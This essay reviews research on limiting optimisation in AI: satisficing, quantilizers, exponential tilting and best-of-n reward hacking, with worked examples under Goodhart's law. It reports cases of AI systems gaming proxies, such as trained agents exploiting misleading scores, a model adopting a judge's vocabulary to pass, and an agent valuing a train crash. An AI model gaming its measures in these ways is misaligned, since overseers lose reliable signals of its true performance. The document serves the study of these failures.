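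In 2024, Heitzig and colleagues published a basic algorithm for hitting a target on average. They illustrate it with a robot that shops for apples. The robot can walk to the market, which always works, take public transport, which gets it there two times in three, or stay at home. At the market it can buy three apples or six. The algorithm first works out the range of expected totals that each choice allows:

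| Choice | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the target is 2.5 apples. The robot can mix a choice that gives too many with one that gives too few. If it walks and buys three apples with probability 5/6, and otherwise stays at home, it gets 5/6 × 3 = 2.5 on average. It can also take public transport, which gives an average of between 2 and 4 apples, depending on how many it buys. The target is a quarter of the way up that range, so if the robot reaches the market, it buys three apples with probability ¾ and six with probability ¼, for an average of 3.75. It reaches the market with probability 2/3, so the overall average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

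Meeting a target on average does not make an agent safe. Heitzig and colleagues point out that an agent told to restore the pre-industrial climate could randomise between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming, with probabilities that give the right mean temperature. Their algorithm therefore looks for intermediate actions, and they propose additional safety criteria, such as how much an action changes the environment. These criteria also address Armstrong's complaint about undefined behaviour, because they help the agent choose between actions that would all meet the target.

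*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The user specifies a set of acceptable combinations, such as ten pieces of fruit, apples or oranges, at no more than one euro each. The set must be convex, meaning that any mixture of two acceptable combinations is also acceptable. The agent keeps the expected totals within this set and never merges them into a single score. However, if the set required only that both expected surpluses be positive, the coin flip between (+3, −1) and (−1, +3) would pass, even though one surplus is negative every time. The method guarantees success if the target is feasible, but the proof assumes a correct model of a finite environment that never returns to an earlier state, and real environments rarely meet these conditions.

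SatisfIA describes its approach as "fundamentally different" from satisficing. According to the project, satisficing does not address Goodhart's law, because a satisficer still has an objective where more is better and only stops short of the maximum. This contradicts JenniferRM's thesis. The criticism is fairer to Armstrong's satisficer, which aims for at least 9 paperclips and rates 9 million just as highly, than to JenniferRM, who would stop at a normal amount of fruit and regard a huge pile as a mistake.

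An aspiration does not fully escape Goodhart's law either. A thermometer reading is still a proxy, and an agent could keep it in the right range by cooling the thermometer. Heitzig and colleagues also acknowledge that their agent might get another agent to maximise for it, and the project's current scope does not include a rule against this. Armstrong raised a similar problem in 2011.

### A language model with thresholds

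*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above set thresholds on average. It needs no further training. As the model writes each token, SITAlign takes ten candidates, estimates the rewards each would lead to, and makes those with better estimates more likely. Harmlessness affects the choice only as much as needed to meet its threshold.

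The idea is based on a small test of whether answers keep getting safer as their harmlessness score rises. The researchers had a language model answer prompts from a safety dataset, scored the answers with a reward model on a scale from −36 to 0, and asked GPT-4 which ones were harmless. GPT-4 judged over 90% of the answers that scored −12 or higher to be harmless, so the researchers concluded that a threshold of about −12 was enough.

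They then compared SITAlign with MOD, which maximises a weighted combination of rewards. They measured the win-tie rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 rated an answer at least as highly as the baseline model's. SITAlign had a 22.3% higher win-tie rate for helpfulness and still met its harmlessness threshold, but MOD did better on harmlessness. When the researchers raised the threshold, helpfulness fell, while harmlessness improved slightly and then levelled off.

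These results show that a threshold can be a worthwhile trade-off, but "good enough" is not very strict here, since up to one answer in ten above the threshold may be harmful. Because the threshold applies to an average, a score of −2 can also offset one of −22. SITAlign still maximises helpfulness, so it optimises that proxy as hard as before, apart from a penalty for straying too far from the original model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether satisficing reduces the over-optimisation of rewards, the benefit JenniferRM claims for it.

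SITAlign offers a way to find a threshold by raising the score until an independent judge sees little further improvement. JenniferRM shares the intuition that a score can be high enough and, like Dima and colleagues, wants to satisfy several needs at once. But the essay has no such test, no exact rule for choosing among acceptable options and nothing to stop an AI from rewriting itself. Its main addition is the debrief, through which someone who follows JenniferRM's advice can find out that the target itself was wrong. Sally, by contrast, never asks whether paperclips are worth having, and a shopping robot with the wrong target will keep buying the wrong number of apples. The essay does not explain how to build an AI that would discover such a mistake in its own target.

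## Can a precise rule for stopping short prevent Goodhart's law?

JenniferRM kept the mathematics behind the essay private, but other authors have published exact rules for stopping short of the maximum. There is no evidence that any of these rules matches what JenniferRM had in mind, though they make it possible to calculate how much protection stopping at "good enough" provides and when it fails.

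### Choosing at random from the top

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such rule in a 2016 workshop paper. An agent that follows it is called a quantilizer. The rule starts from a base distribution, which gives the probability that a trusted source, such as a human or an untuned model, would take each action. A quantilizer ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, weighted by base probability. If q is 0.1, it picks from the best-scoring tenth of what the trusted source might do. If q is 1, it imitates the source. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions the source might take.

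*New paper*, MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, presents this rule as a formal version of satisficing. The rule also resolves Armstrong's complaint that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined, because it gives every acceptable action an exact probability.

The rule comes with a guarantee. Let B(a) be the base probability of an action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The actions in the top fraction have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1, and gives all other actions a probability of zero. Therefore:

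Q(a) ≤ B(a) / q

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Now suppose that each action has a hidden cost c(a) that the proxy misses, and that this cost is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives:

average cost under Q ≤ (1/q) × average cost under B

The expected hidden harm is at most ten times that of the trusted source when q = 0.1, and at most a hundred times when q = 0.01. Taylor proved that quantilizing achieves the highest average proxy score of any rule that keeps the harm within such a bound.

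A hundredfold increase in the risk of disaster may still be too much. If a human would cause a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 may cause one as often as once in 100. Over 100 independent decisions, the chance of at least one disaster is up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, compared with about 1% for the human. The guarantee is weaker against disasters that take several steps. Suppose a disaster requires ten unusual actions in a row, each with a base probability of 1 in 100. The human would almost never take all ten, but an agent that quantilizes afresh at each step with q = 0.01 could take all ten with certainty. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

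The best q depends on the base distribution's proxy scores and hidden cost. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the guaranteed performance as the quantilizer's average proxy score minus k/q, where k is an upper bound on the base distribution's average hidden cost. Suppose that a human's actions score 5 on average and that k is 0.2. Imitating the human (q = 1) then guarantees 5 − 0.2 = 4.8. If the best tenth of those actions scores 9 on average, q = 0.1 guarantees 9 − 2 = 7. If the best hundredth scores 12, q = 0.01 guarantees only 12 − 20 = −8.

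The guarantee also needs a limit on hidden benefits. Suppose half of a human's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half a hidden loss of 1,000. These average to zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might choose only from the harmful half. Carey proves that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In the simplest, a car between two hills had to reach a finish line quickly, but its score measured how far right it was. An agent trained on the score parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot got points for leaning forward, and the trained agent leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which an agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better than the agents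 trained on the score. They did somewhat worse than imitation at the car and pinball tasks, and one of them, with q = 0.01, did substantially better than imitation at the robot task. The pinball result is awkward for the theory because pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied. One reason may be that the quantilizers learned from a limited number of human games, 380 for pinball, and could only approximate the rule. On the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, someone who co-wrote a proposal for risk-averse AIs tells a reader that how to train a quantilizer is "an open problem".

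Quantilizing helps with Armstrong's worry that a satisficer would turn itself into a maximiser. MIRI points out that delegating to a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice but is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the trusted source would build a maximiser once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 would do so at most once in 10,000 decisions.

### Tilting the odds

A quantilizer has a sharp cut-off, below which an action has no chance at all. Exponential tilting instead reweights the base distribution smoothly towards higher proxy scores, with one setting, λ, for strength. If s(a) is the score of an action, its new probability is:

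T(a) = B(a) × exp(s(a)/λ) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When one action scores λ more than another, tilting multiplies the odds of choosing it over the other by about 2.7, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

Relative entropy measures how far the new distribution has moved from the base:

relative entropy = Σ T(a) × ln(T(a)/B(a))

Relative entropy is zero if the new distribution is identical to the base and grows as the two diverge. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives tilting as the choice that maximises the average score minus λ times the relative entropy. No other distribution can have the same average score and a smaller relative entropy, because its total would then be higher than the maximum. If the base gives n actions equal probability, relative entropy is ln n minus the new distribution's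 entropy, which measures how spread out that distribution is. Tilting then gives the distribution with the highest entropy for a given average score.

Many developers already optimise language models for this objective through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a reward model on people's preferences, then train the language model to score highly with that model without moving too far from its original behaviour.

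Gans gives an example with three possible outputs, which can be called A, B and C. Their base probabilities are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy ranks A above B correctly, but it gives the highest score to C, which is rare and the worst of the three. Gans calculates the true averages for the base distribution and the maximiser, and the other results follow from the same figures:

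| Rule | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.621 | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.624 | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |
| Tilting, λ = 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.82 |
| Tilting, λ = 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.78 |
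| Tilting, λ = 0.001 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |
| Maximiser | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.40 |

Both rules improve on the base distribution at moderate settings but are as bad as the maximiser at extreme ones. Protection therefore depends on the setting, and the proxy is little help in choosing it. Between q = 0.5 and q = 0.02, the average proxy score rises by only 0.02 while the true value falls by more than half.

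The smallest departure from the base doesn't guarantee the best result either. With λ at about 0.027, tilting reaches the same average score as the quantilizer with q = 0.5, with slightly lower relative entropy (0.656 against 0.673). But it chooses C almost 8% of the time instead of 4%, and its true value is 0.86 instead of 0.88. Relative entropy limits the overall change, whereas the quantilizer limits how much more likely any single action can become. The quantilizer's limit matters more when the danger is one rare action.

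### Finding the turning point

If the right place to stop depends on the case, it has to be found for each one. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) study best-of-n, a simple way of optimising a language model's answers. The model writes n answers and a reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger n means more optimisation pressure. As n grows, the true quality of the chosen answer may rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

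Khalaf and colleagues state that, for any bounded measure of true quality, the expected quality of the answer the proxy ranks highest among n samples changes direction at most once as n grows. I think this is too general. Suppose that answers in the bottom half of the proxy's ranking are good, those between the 50th and 99th percentiles are bad, those between the 99th and 99.99th are good, and the top 0.01% are bad. The chance of choosing a good answer falls from 51% for n = 1 to 10% for n = 10, rises to 94% for n = 500, and falls to almost zero for n = 100,000. Their claim does hold if true quality changes direction only once along the ranking, as it would if higher scores indicated better answers up to some point and worse ones beyond it.

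The HedgeTune method looks for the turning point using a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score. In a softer version of best-of-n, which favours high-scoring answers without always taking the top one, the turning point comes when proxy rank and true quality stop being correlated among the answers the rule currently selects. Before that point, answers with higher proxy scores still tend to be better.

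In one experiment, a small language model wrote 60,000 answers to a single prompt. The researchers made the proxy equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. Even when the reversal affected only the top 5%, the softer rule with a well-chosen setting achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Best-of-n should start to do worse at roughly that point, because 50 random answers have a 92% chance of including at least one from the top 5%.

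A second experiment used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, and reward models that the researchers had trained on imperfect preference data. The researchers could find a setting that avoided over-optimisation where it occurred, but when the proxy was at odds with the true reward throughout, the best setting was not to optimise at all.

The method needs some data on true reward, at least once, to calibrate the setting. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting this data from a stronger model used as a judge, or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. These may be much better than the original proxy, but they are still proxies. In the second experiment, the "true" reward was the output of a reward model.

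Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic. They argue that training never produces exactly the behaviour developers specify, that developers never specify exactly what they want, and that nobody can locate in advance the point at which the resulting gap becomes dangerous. They conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. Their argument is compatible with HedgeTune, which finds the turning point only after someone has judged a sample of answers. Such judging is feasible for summaries and chat replies, but much less so for actions whose harm appears years later or cannot be undone. If Maier and colleagues are right, though, developers cannot know where to set the principled limit and would have to leave a wide margin.

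### What kind of error the proxy makes

The distribution of the proxy's errors affects whether an agent needs to stop short at all. Earlier results on light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors assumed that the size of an error is independent of the goal's value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They keep only cases where the proxy M exceeds a threshold m, and study how the average value of the goal G changes as m rises. Shrinking q in a quantilizer raises the threshold in the same way.

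Majka and El-Mhamdi first consider a goal and an error that both follow bell curves, with the goal varying more than the error. Selecting harder on the proxy then keeps improving the goal without limit, even if the goal and error are related. For example, if the goal has a variance of 4 and an unrelated error has a variance of 1, the average goal among cases with a proxy above m is about 0.8m for large m. The correlation between proxy and goal among the selected cases still shrinks to zero. They call this "benign", so a vanishing correlation is not by itself a reason to stop.

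In their second case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the goal is smallest. Selecting for high scores then drives the goal towards zero, its lowest possible value. For large m, the average goal is roughly

(η/m)^(b−1)

where η is the smallest possible error and a larger b means a lighter tail. With η = 1 and m = 10, it is about 0.01 if b = 3 and 0.001 if b = 4. The lighter tail does more damage here, which is the opposite of what one might expect, because a high score then points even more strongly to a low goal. So it is not enough to know how often large errors occur. One also needs to know which options have them, and the options that matter most are extreme ones that few people have tried.

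Errors among ordinary options can be just as harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. The most common one has a base probability of 50% and no true value, but the proxy gives it the highest score, 0.90. The optimiser can only shift probability towards one end or the other of a fixed scale, and only by a limited amount. It still raises the probability of the worthless output to about 92%. The average true value falls from 0.3085 to about 0.042, while the average proxy score is 0.870.

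No output became twice as likely, so a quantilizer would allow a change this modest. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 would choose the worthless output every time. Its guarantee would still hold but wouldn't help, because a limit of twice an already high loss rules out almost nothing. With a different proxy, which overrated two rare outputs, the same restricted optimiser nearly doubled the true value, to 0.603. Stopping early protects only against mistakes that are rare in the base distribution.

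Wahi also reports a practical case in which a revised prompt raised a language model's pass rate on one measure of its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had adopted the vocabulary the judge preferred but was no more precise at finding defects.

### A value function with one mistake

The case for some limit is strongest when the optimiser is very powerful. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) starts from researchers who test an agent's values before they let it optimise the world. The paper calls a value function catastrophic if optimising it without limit always drives human value to its minimum, whatever the starting point and method of optimisation.

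In their railway example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. Humans value letting both trains go straight at 0.9, turning only the second at 0.7, turning only the first at 0.4, and turning both, which causes a crash, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three outcomes but values the crash at 1, so a maximiser with these values will crash the trains.

Cross and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many outcomes and humans consider none of them perfect, one mistake is enough to make a catastrophic value function possible. A test would therefore have to rule out every error. For example, 20 switches have about a million settings, and an agent with a catastrophic value function could value all but one of them correctly. If outcomes vary continuously, catastrophic value functions can pass any test that allows some error, however strict it is. The proof adds a narrow spike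 to the agent's values at the outcome that humans like least.

These results show that catastrophic value functions exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues call the spike "not particularly natural" and would expect most natural value functions that passed a strict test to be well aligned. But they also found that an agent can care about everything humans care about and still get the trade-offs badly wrong. For example, a restaurant agent that values the number of meals and customer satisfaction might sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

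They recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers. Suppose human signal operators let both trains go straight most of the time and cause a crash once in 10,000 times. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the agent's mistaken values would cause a crash once in 1,000 times and otherwise send both trains straight. Its average value is 0.999 × 0.9, or about 0.90, whereas the maximiser gets zero. That is much better, but no railway would accept ten times as many crashes as human operators cause.

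### Should a well-informed agent simply maximise?

Under all of these rules, an agent knowingly gives up some of what its proxy measures. The main theoretical objection to stopping short is that an agent that understood its proxy would have no reason to do this. In Gans's example, an agent that knew why C scores so highly would always choose A and get 0.9, more than either rule achieves at any setting. The ideal maximiser in *AISC team report* has no need to satisfice because its well-calibrated beliefs let it correct for a proxy's overestimates.

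A maximising agent's choices may still look cautious. In one of the report's simulations, the proxy measures some actions much less accurately than others, so an extremely high score is usually a sign of a bad measurement, and the best choice has a fairly modest score. An observer might think the agent was satisficing, when it was maximising and allowing for measurement error.

The reply is that real agents lack calibration. Their starting beliefs are hard to specify, and the calculations are often too demanding. Optimisation also tends to lead away from cases where designers have data, so the agent has to rely on its assumptions where they are least tested. If those assumptions are wrong, the agent's estimate of the true goal is another proxy, and maximising it is again subject to Goodhart's law. Adding beliefs about how reliable those beliefs are only moves the problem to the added beliefs.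 The AI researcher Abram Demski once claimed that Bayesian reasoning, which updates beliefs by the rules of probability, defeats at least the regressional form of the law, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*.

I find this reply convincing as a case against maximising an estimate blindly, but a quantilizer's designers also need to know roughly how much hidden harm the trusted source's actions cause on average in order to choose q. They can often learn this from a record of ordinary behaviour, whereas a maximiser needs accurate beliefs about extreme actions that nobody has taken. This advantage disappears if the worst harms are too rare or too delayed to appear in the record.
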